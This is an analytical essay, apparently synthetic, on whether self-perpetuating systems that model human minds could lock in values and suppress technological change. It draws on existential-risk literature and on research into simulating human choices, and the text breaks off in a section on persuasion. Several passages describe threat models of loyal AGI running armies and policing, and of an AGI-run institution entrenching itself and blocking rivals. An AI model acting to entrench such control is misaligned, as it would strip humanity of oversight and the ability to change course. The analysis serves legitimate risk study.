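# Lock-in by self-perpetuating systems that model human values, and whether they could suppress technological change

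## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

A self-perpetuating system is a society, an institution, a machine or a mixture of these that tends to restore itself and keep going when something disturbs it. Churches, legal systems and ruling parties all do this to some degree, but not well enough to have lasted unchanged. Some philosophers and economists who study existential risk (the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct or have its potential permanently and drastically curtailed) have asked whether a future system could preserve itself more effectively, and whether that would be cause for alarm.

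In this scenario, a system comes to understand people well enough to predict and influence what they believe and want. Discontent never builds up, because the system either resolves it or prevents it. The system also detects rivals and inventions that might disrupt the arrangement early enough to stop them or take them over. The arrangement then lasts as long as the physical world allows. The scenario so far doesn't specify whether the people living in it are miserable, contented or flourishing.

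### The argument, premise by premise

1. Past social orders ended because of dissent, the death or mistakes of leaders, rivals and new technology.
2. Better knowledge of human cognition lets a system foresee and shape what people believe and want.
3. This removes the internal causes of change.
4. The system can also foresee disruption from outside, inventions included, and block or absorb it.
5. So the system lasts indefinitely.
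6. How bad that is depends on the values the system carries.

The full chain is a reconstruction. Several authors defend parts of it, but they do not all rely on the same steps, so it matters which authors defend which steps.

Premise 1 has the most historical evidence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion. For example, the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument about totalitarian states in Econlib's *what the future* (2005), which quotes from one of his book chapters. Soviet killing fell greatly after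 Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping began to move China toward a market economy after Mao died, and military defeat ended Hitler's Reich in under thirteen years. Caplan asks whether these short lives were inherent in totalitarianism or were lucky accidents from which a later regime could learn.

It is less clear how much each cause matters. Caplan thinks the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and colleagues contrast this with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, since Caplan's claim is about doctrine and Sandberg's is about time in office. But if, as Sandberg's figure suggests, most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, a regime that solves ageing is still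 exposed to those other causes. The argument therefore requires nearly all the causes of change to be removed, and to stay absent at the same time.

Premise 2, on knowledge of minds, has much less precedent in earlier work. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. At the end of the note he suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable", but he does not say how the mind control would work. Caplan is more specific in a passage of his chapter that he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. He writes that a regime could use genetic tests to keep people with a disposition to critical thinking out of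 the ruling party, or could breed loyal citizens and raise them in state institutions. Such control over which minds come into existence requires some knowledge of what makes people docile, but far less than a working model of what a given person will think next week.

Caplan and the philosopher William MacAskill also supply premise 3, the claim that internal causes of change would disappear. Caplan argues that after a fairly short period of such breeding, a secret sceptic would be extremely unlikely to rise to the top. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects the subjects of a future dictatorship to endorse their ruler because someone will have designed them to. He mainly means artificial beings, whose makers could choose their preferences, but adds that parents or states might one day choose the preferences of biological children too.

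Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reach premise 3 without relying on premise 2. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or beat any given human at every task, at no greater cost. Their argument does not require superintelligence. A regime with loyal AGI systems could have them run the army, the police, the power stations and the administration, so there would be no human soldiers to mutiny, and it could monitor the rest of the population. It would then not need to control what people believe. If this is right, doubts about how far anyone can predict or shape human thought undermine only one argument for the conclusion that internal change could stop.

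Premise 4 concerns disruption, meaning unplanned change forced on a system by rebels, rivals, natural events or new technology. Here again Finnveden and colleagues emphasize power more than foresight. Their "dominant institution" has uncontested military and economic dominance over its world, can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to its goals, and tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible. They argue that it could prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or escaping into uninhabited parts of space. They describe halting technology in general as an extreme option for an institution afraid of any novelty. MacAskill addresses foresight, expecting advanced AI to forecast further ahead and so spare rulers many of the unforced errors that undid earlier regimes. He also points to technological maturity,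 the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented and a system would have none left to suppress.

*AGI and Lock-in* again makes the boldest claim for premise 5, which concerns indefinite duration. It argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions. The main limits on "indefinitely" are an encounter with a powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. The claim is about feasibility, and the paper says little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution, so it cannot serve as a forecast.

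Premise 6 is the least contested. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They also think that some stability may be necessary for basic human rights or liberal democracy to survive in the very long run.

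### Lock-in, stability and value drift

*AGI and Lock-in* defines a lock-in event as a moment before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which there is significantly less, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. This differs from ordinary speech, where something is locked in if nobody can change it. Human extinction is a lock-in event under the paper's definition. So is a moment when many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though this involves no tyrant or fixed way of life.

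Global value lock-in applies the same pattern to the values of those who hold power. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. After it happens, every powerful actor's values come from "a much-reduced subset of the original possibilities", and there is very little chance that anyone who holds power in that civilisation, then or later, will adopt values outside it. Permanent global value lock-in would last until the civilisation ended. Finnveden and colleagues also apply the term to shorter episodes that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable humanity's long-run future is.

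Stability, unlike lock-in, is a condition rather than an event. An institution, or any other feature of the world, is very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still treating things like the weather as random. Under this definition, a person can meaningfully say "there is a 50% chance that this institution is very stable", because the person does not know whether the institution is very stable, though the observer would. Stability can also be partial. For example, a constitution might withstand everything except a vote of the citizens.

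Stability and lock-in can occur separately. The Earth's orbit has been stable throughout human history, but no event in that history locked it in. Lock-in without stability is also possible. MacAskill asks readers to consider whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but the outcome of the contest could still have settled a great deal about the long run.

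Value drift occurs when the goals of a person, machine or institution change in a way that it would not have endorsed given its earlier goals. A court that extends an old guarantee of free speech to radio has not drifted if the drafters would have approved. It has drifted if it slowly comes to treat the guarantee as having no force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that what counts as drift depends on the goal, and a system in a changing world will keep meeting cases that its founders never considered.

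### MacAskill's objection to the word

MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he still finds the term awkward. It suggests a state that society cannot leave, perhaps because nobody in it has a good way out. That excludes rulers who could change course at any time but never will, such as a secure dictator who likes the world as it is. MacAskill thinks such rulers are among the central cases the concept should cover.

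He rejects one possible repair, which is to call a society locked in whenever its present state is very likely to persist, because too much depends on what counts as the same state. A loose standard would include societies that are not locked in, while a strict one would exclude a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust, since its state keeps changing. The definition by uncertainty avoids both faults, but nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and other ways in which the past constrains the future.

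MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post from Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, grants that this may be the more precise term but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across. The older term remains in common use, and it covers unwillingness to change as well as inability.

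### Neighbouring ideas

Path-dependence in its ordinary sense is common and mostly harmless. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the term for the way past decisions steer later ones, and reserves "lock-in" for the processes that make a particular choice hard to reverse. Sunk costs and organisational routines often entrench a choice more than its technical merit does. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. Typists learned it, manufacturers kept making it, and hardly anyone now thinks switching is worth the trouble. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, similarly treats lock-in as a stricter form of path-dependence in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. MacAskill finds this sense too narrow. It also sets no minimum duration, so a coal plant with forty years left to run can qualify.

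Stagnation means that technology, the economy or society stops developing. It can happen without lock-in, as when Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its period of isolation but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Lock-in can also happen without stagnation. Under a permanent constitution, the economy could keep growing and people could keep inventing things, provided that no invention threatened the constitution.

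Totalitarianism is a way of ruling. According to the abstract of Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, its main aim is to radically change human behaviour, turning ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. It can exist without lock-in, as in Hitler's Germany, which locked in very little about its own future. Lock-in is also possible without totalitarianism. In MacAskill's example of designed citizens, the rulers know for certain that nobody will rebel, so they have no need to spy on anyone. An estimate of how likely one is will therefore be a poor estimate for the other. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Even if that number is right, it doesn't cover lasting regimes that don't use terror.

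### Who or what is in charge

The scenario reads differently depending on whether the system has a ruler, runs on machines, or has nobody directing it.

To illustrate a system with a ruler, MacAskill imagines that Stalin in the 1950s could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and the regime would not have needed a successor. Change from within could come only from Stalin himself, if he reconsidered or his copies quarreled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that copies of one human brain could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

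A system run by machines could continue long after its founders die. MacAskill imagines a global hegemon that gives an AGI the single goal of enforcing a constitution, along with the power to do so, and keeps copies of the original AGI to check its successors against. With the founders dead, no dictator is left who could change his mind. The system could still fail if the machines' goals changed as they learned, or if the founders specified those goals badly at the start.

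Bostrom's note includes an example of a system that nobody directs, a moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, people have a self-interested reason to join, and the code may become universal without a government imposing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions shape users, users shape AI systems, and AI systems shape institutions. In the model, each pass through the loop slows change in values. This result is theoretical and doesn't rest on observations of any society. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows that values might settle without much deliberate effort if technology had matured, people no longer died of old age, and AI systems were easy to align with any goal and equally capable whichever goal they had.

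Premise 4 fits this undirected kind of system worst. A dictator or a constitutional AGI can decide to ban a line of research and have someone enforce the ban. A moral code or a feedback loop can make an invention unpopular or unprofitable, but it has no institution that monitors for the invention that would end it.

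## How writers on existential risk classify stagnant and dystopian worlds

A society can stop developing because a government forbids new technology, or because nobody in it can restart development. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts both as ways for humanity to lose its future without dying out. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and only permanent damage to all of humanity counts as existential. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He also classes a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided that it ends.

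He divides existential risks into four classes:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
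- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things that humans value, or keeps only a tiny part of them.

### Crunches and shrieks

The second entry in Bostrom's list of crunches is "Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium stops technological progress". He imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement coming to dominate the world. If it had advanced surveillance or mind-control technologies by then, it could protect itself against insurrection and might permanently prevent humanity from reaching a posthuman level. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state breeds and conditions its citizens to be content. Most of them like their lives, so a crunch need not be a miserable world.

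Bostrom adds that even without a government, a world might stagnate permanently because of some other stable social equilibrium. Many regions struggle to build institutions that can support high growth, and in many places progress has stopped or reversed for long periods. This is decent evidence that progress can stop locally, but much weaker evidence that it could stop everywhere and for good, because a stalled region can still copy its neighbours or be conquered by them.

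The third shriek on the list is a "repressive totalitarian global regime". Like the regime in the crunch, this is a stable and misguided world government, perhaps with mistaken religious or ethical convictions, but it rules a posthuman world and chooses to realise only a very small part of the good that such a world could contain. Bostrom suggests that a small group could set one up if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The two regimes differ in their technology rather than their cruelty, so even a gentle government would cause a crunch if it banned research for ever.

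A machine that suppresses progress doesn't fit neatly into any one of these classes. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He thinks this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. So the same stagnant human population could belong to different classes depending on how sophisticated the machine was.

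Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs. He advised readers to keep them in mind but not let them dominate, and to reconsider if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He thought shrieks had "substantial probability". He put no numbers on either judgement, but he tried to list the entries within each class in rough order of probability. The static equilibrium is second of the four crunches he named, and the repressive regime is last of the three shrieks. If he was right, a lasting system that keeps advanced technology and uses it badly deserves more worry than one that freezes technology.

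### Later classifications

Bostrom revised his scheme in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He largely kept his definition of existential risk, but specified that the potential at stake is for "desirable future development". Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics of this approach, summarise the new classes in their chapter *Democratising Risk* (2024). All four are defined in terms of technological maturity, which Bostrom uses here to mean the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

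Human extinction means humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. Permanent stagnation means humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses without recovering, keeps collapsing, or levels off. Flawed realisation means humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way. Subsequent ruination means humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. Crunches fit under permanent stagnation and shrieks under flawed realisation. Whimpers are harder to place, since the gradual loss could come from an original flaw or from something that went wrong later.

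In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". His scheme doesn't mention technological maturity. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave "a world in chains" as an example of a dystopia, in which a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives. He granted that this may still sound technologically impossible, but said that not much would need to change from certain present trends.

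Ord then divides dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. An encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains the types with its own examples.

An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to the entry, North Korea is arguably a stable local case.

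An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill anyone who didn't. The system can persist without a ruler or any special knowledge of human minds.

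A desired dystopia is a world that most people want, so it needs explaining why it counts as a dystopia. The entry borrows an example from Bostrom, in which a civilisation hands over its work to digital minds or AI agents that turn out not to be conscious. The civilisation might appear to thrive, and its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living, but it would contain nobody whose welfare mattered. This is an odd example of a world that people desire, since it may contain nobody who experiences anything.

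### Three worlds in each scheme

Three hypothetical worlds each last as long as civilisation does. The first is contented and has stopped inventing things, the second is a police state that its subjects fear, and the third is rich, technologically mature and devoted to a single unchanging creed. The definitions classify them as follows.

| World | Bostrom's 2002 classes | Bostrom's 2013 classes | Ord's dystopias |
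|---|---|---|---|
| Contented, without invention | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Desired, if it is a dystopia at all |
| Feared police state | Crunch if it stops short of posthumanity, otherwise possibly a shriek | Permanent stagnation if it stops short of maturity, otherwise flawed realisation | Enforced |
| Rich, with one fixed creed | Shriek, if the creed rules out most of what is desirable | Flawed realisation, on the same condition | Any of the three, or none if the creed is good enough |

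The schemes disagree most about the contented world. To call it a crunch, Bostrom needs to know only that its people never become posthuman. Ord's scheme has no separate class for a civilisation that levels off, so the contented world is a catastrophe only if it has little or no value. That depends on the moral theory. The EA Forum's entry points out that a classical utilitarian might call it a dystopia if everyone lived for ever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, because a world optimised for positive experience would be enormously better. Most other people would probably be surprised to hear it called that. (Whether contentment makes such a world good is a further question.)

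Bostrom classifies a police state differently depending on its level of technology, while Ord gives it the same label at any level. Bostrom's distinction is more useful for judging whether an invention could bring the regime down, because no major inventions would remain to threaten a police state at technological maturity.

The creed could fit any of Ord's headings. Most people might believe in it, a priesthood might impose it, or everyone might privately reject it but punish dissenters for fear of being punished themselves. An outside observer could have trouble telling these cases apart. As *The Precipice* notes, truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread and last, and it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate. The number of believers is therefore weak evidence that a creed is right, particularly if the creed discourages argument.

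A system that shapes what people want could also move a society from one of Ord's types to another. If the police state made its subjects approve of it, it would change from an enforced dystopia to a desired one, even if nothing else about their lives changed.

### Who decides what potential is worth having?

All these schemes classify worlds by what humanity has lost, so they depend on a view of what it could have had. Cremer and Kemp object that this view usually comes from a small group. They point out that under Bostrom's definitions, it would be an existential catastrophe if humans lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, just as it would be if they went extinct in a nuclear war in the near future. They expect many people to deny that these outcomes are morally equivalent.

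Bostrom's classes don't strictly imply that the billion-year society and the nuclear war are equally bad. Extinction and stagnation are separate classes, and two outcomes can both be catastrophes without being equally bad. The objection has more force against a rule that aims only to avoid existential catastrophe, since such a rule gives no reason to prefer the billion-year society to the nuclear war.

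Cremer and Kemp trace the definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. Transhumanism finds value in exploring posthuman ways of living. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest total well-being, including that of people who might come to exist. Strong longtermism holds that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. To show that this combination is unusual, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male. Neither survey asked about stagnation. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unpopular view may still be correct. They argue that relying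 on one unrepresentative view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

Ord's definition looks less exposed to this criticism, because he takes humanity's potential to be the whole set of possible futures and leaves open which of them are best. He proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this question would have to be settled first, because otherwise nobody can say which developments threaten humanity's potential, or when the risk is low enough to begin reflecting. They also think that Ord is not neutral in practice. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but in their view he doesn't explain why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

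Cremer and Kemp mention a reasonable objection to their own argument, which is that people can try to avoid some outcomes without agreeing on an ideal. Almost nobody would want to live in a nuclear winter, for example, and an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options at once. They accept this for extinction but expect much more disagreement about anything short of it. One could also defend Ord by saying that he only wants to keep options open. Cremer and Kemp reply that he presumably wants to keep open only the morally valuable ones, and picking those out already requires a value judgement.

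Bostrom conceded part of this in 2002. He wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though some would qualify under most reasonable interpretations. He also noted that if "desirable" gives special weight to people now alive, a smooth arrival of posthumanity eighty years later could count as a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people might be dead by then. He left that problem unresolved. He attached no such warning to crunches, whose definition doesn't contain the word "desirable". But treating the failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe also requires a value judgement, and Cremer and Kemp are right to bring it into the open. They credit Bostrom for stating his transhumanist commitments explicitly, since readers can then see them and disagree.

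Cremer and Kemp propose separating the scientific questions from the ethical ones. Researchers could study the causes of global catastrophes and human extinction, while philosophers could study whether extinction would be bad ("extinction ethics") and which forms of society are good or bad ("existential ethics"). Cremer and Kemp also suggest that it may be easier to start by listing dystopias that most theories of value would reject than to agree on humanity's potential. The police state would probably go on such a list, but the contented world without invention probably wouldn't, at least not without a long argument.

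### The argument against two kinds of future

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, accepts that a permanent global totalitarian regime would be an existential catastrophe. But it argues that people who care impartially about the long-term future should not make avoiding such catastrophes their only priority. It therefore rejects Maxipok, Bostrom's name for the rule that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

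In the paper's example, small terrorist groups can make biological weapons that would kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. Under Maxipok, governments should form it, even though it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making future civilisation 5% less valuable at all times.

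To see why that might be a mistake, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the world government, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. With the government, these become P′ and K′. Counting a catastrophic future as worth zero, the effect of forming it is:

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The paper calls the left term "existential impact" and the right term "trajectory impact". If bioterrorism is the only existential risk, P is 0.99, P′ is 1 and K′ is 0.95K. The existential impact is then a gain of 0.01K and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05K, for a net loss of 0.04K. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. These numbers are assumed, and the result holds only if the 5% loss persists. People who expect such effects to fade would deny that it does.

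Maxipok would be safe to follow if losses like this were rare. The paper defines "Dichotomy" as the claim that possible futures fall almost entirely into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that no action can move them outside those clusters. Bostrom had made the more cautious claim that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely scenarios divide in this way. Dichotomy seems doubtful on its face, because a permanent dictator could want the best possible world, the worst possible one or anything in between.

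One defence, which Bostrom has also suggested, is that sufficiently good civilisations keep improving until they approach the best possible path. A society that achieved 1% of possible value might go on to achieve 90%. But a secure dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep from being persuaded. In an economic version of the defence, people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak concern for morality would eventually determine how very rich people spend most of their resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some people might want to collect star systems as others collect stamps, and that people with moral aims might have the wrong ones and build endless temples to their god. The rich world with one fixed creed could go wrong in this way.

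Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and that many decent futures would come close to it. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people living happy and free lives at any one time. Few people would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If a hell with ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, terrible futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one less terrible could be extremely valuable.

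Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources produced over a thousand times as much value as other likely good uses. Any future that didn't aim at the best use would then be nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. It argues that even if it is, different groups might divide space among themselves, and a future in which the right group held 30% of the resources would achieve roughly 30% of the possible value. This main reason for expecting intermediate outcomes doesn't apply if a single system controls everything, because there are no separate groups to divide the resources. Such outcomes remain possible, since a sole ruler could still split the resources between pleasure, good causes and mistaken ones.

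Uncertainty is a further reason to doubt Dichotomy. Someone unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or are spread evenly should expect a mixture of the two patterns, which includes plenty of futures in the middle. This would not hold if much more were at stake when Dichotomy was true, but the paper finds no reliable way to compare the stakes across moral theories.

If this is right, Bostrom's and Ord's classes describe some of the worst permanent outcomes but leave out many others that matter, because each scheme requires a drastic loss. They would include a fixed creed that destroyed nine-tenths of the future's value but not one that destroyed a twentieth, even if people could prevent the smaller loss more easily. The paper therefore proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", events in which the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least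 0.1%. The strong world government exceeds that threshold by a factor of forty, although it is neither a crunch nor a shriek and might not seem dystopian to anyone living under it.

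## How knowledge of human minds could keep a system in place

A stagnant or dystopian world is a permanent loss only if something keeps it from changing. In the scenario's second premise, knowledge of human minds prevents change. A system might use this knowledge to predict dissent before anyone organises it, to persuade people one by one, to shape the values of the next generation, or to let people lock in their own beliefs.

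To last, a regime needs a very low risk of falling each year. If that risk is constant, it must be about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, for the regime to have an even chance of surviving a thousand years. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance is about one in 23,000. A technique could therefore make a government much less likely to fall than any past government and still not keep it in place indefinitely.

### Why totalitarian states softened

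Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat*, published in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, explains what such techniques would have to overcome. He blames the softening of totalitarian states mainly on changes of leader. In a passage that Econlib published in 2005, he calls succession "the key to longevity" and argues that a totalitarian state needs new leaders who believe in its doctrine as firmly as the old ones did. But while freer states exist, it has to expose its potential leaders to them, and this contact is demoralising. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but they would presumably be worse at competing with other states.

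A regime could avoid this problem if no freer states were left, which is partly why Caplan distrusts world government. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he warns that people who want a world government to handle global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. A regime could also pick leaders who would keep their faith whatever they saw, which is the purpose of the genetic tests and breeding programmes he discusses. Or it could do without successors, as in MacAskill's example of a Stalin who never dies. Of these methods, only genetic selection relies mainly on knowing what makes people loyal or sceptical.

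Succession also changed policy in communist states more than it changed which party ruled. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for nearly four decades after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party still holds it fifty years after Mao's. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and softened much less, even with a free and much richer state next door. So succession seriously threatens a fixed doctrine, but a regime can survive it, and at least one has done so while keeping most of its doctrine.

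### Predicting dissent before it organises

If a government knew who was likely to rebel, what would provoke them and whom they would join, it could arrest, bribe or promote those few people, or deal with their grievance before it spread. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent internal rebellion unless someone deliberately limits that ability. This is a forecast about future systems, and the present evidence comes from attempts to simulate people's answers and choices.

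In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This suggests that a long conversation reveals a lot about someone's stated opinions, but it is weaker evidence that one could predict what the person would do if the neighbours started a protest.

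Centaur, a model published the following year, predicts people's choices instead of their opinions. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than ten million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The extra training took about five days on one graphics processor.

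The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted each person's next choice in an experiment from what they had done so far. Its score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had given to the option the person then chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. So Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the option people chose, while the specialised models gave it about 57%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

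It could also still predict choices when the story in an experiment changed from spaceships to magic carpets, or when a gambling game with two options gained a third. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data, it scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92. A score of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only about 19% on the answer that people gave, although questions with more possible answers are also harder to predict.

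These scores may overstate how useful such a model would be for foreseeing revolt. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting someone's next choice from generating a realistic series of choices. Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and halfway through, without warning, the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right most of the time, but it will be wrong whenever the player switches, and a government watching for dissent would most need to predict the switches.

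Namazova and colleagues then let Centaur play this game by itself, feeding its own choices back into it. It adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched. They compared these results with artificial data from a standard learning model, and used human data for two other tasks. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. In the other, a card-sorting test that had not been part of its training, it made far more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported a better result for the exploration task, where their simulated players earned about as much as humans and explored in similar ways. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

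Some of Centaur's accuracy may also come from shortcuts. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on the four tasks where it best matched people, but replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this order would no longer have matched the human participants, yet Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. It also did so when the instructions were removed, and on two tasks when it was given only the previous choices. It performed best with the original text, so it did use the context, but Liu and Ding suspect that it also relied on simple patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

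Some critics deny that Centaur models cognition at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found in tests that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans. The objection can hold even where Centaur's behaviour looks human. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the human mix of strategies in one learning task, but points out that it has no explicit mechanism for the strategy that involves planning ahead.

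A government that only wanted to predict what people would do under familiar conditions might not care about the mechanism. It would have to care if it planned to change those conditions, because a model that relies on old patterns can fail when people face a new law, a new drug or a food shortage. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence for simulation. It used Centaur in place of human participants, with 25 simulated people in each experiment, and checked the resulting theories against ten experiments on real humans. It concludes that such theories can generalise to people. But these experiments asked participants to choose between pairs of options, which is very different from deciding whether to join a conspiracy.

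Life outside the laboratory has been much harder to predict. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams used years of detailed data on families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with a few variables. Today's systems might improve on this, but earlier records may contain few signs of future illnesses, accidents and chance meetings.

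Rebels are also rare, which makes them difficult to pick out even with an accurate test. If 10,000 people in a country of 100 million were going to try to organise a revolt, a test that catches 99% of rebels and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 9,900 rebels along with about a million innocent people. A ruthless government could arrest them all, but that would give a million loyal families a reason to hate it. A milder response, such as closer monitoring, would be cheaper and provoke fewer people.

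Finally, people can react to being predicted. Someone who learns that the police expect a protest on Friday can hold it on Thursday, and someone who knows which opinions attract attention can hide them. A government can keep its predictions secret, but it reveals something about them whenever it acts on them. The people it most needs to predict have the strongest reason to study those actions and behave differently. The government would then have to predict how they would respond to its predictions, and data from people who didn't know they were being predicted would be a poor guide.

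### Persuading people one by one

A system that could change people's minds would have less need to find dissidents. It would need to know which arguments move people, by how much and for how long, and people would have to listen to it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains why many researchers expected knowledge of the individual to matter. Campaigns have tried to tailor messages to individuals, but profiling and writing for each person takes a lot of work, which language models could do.

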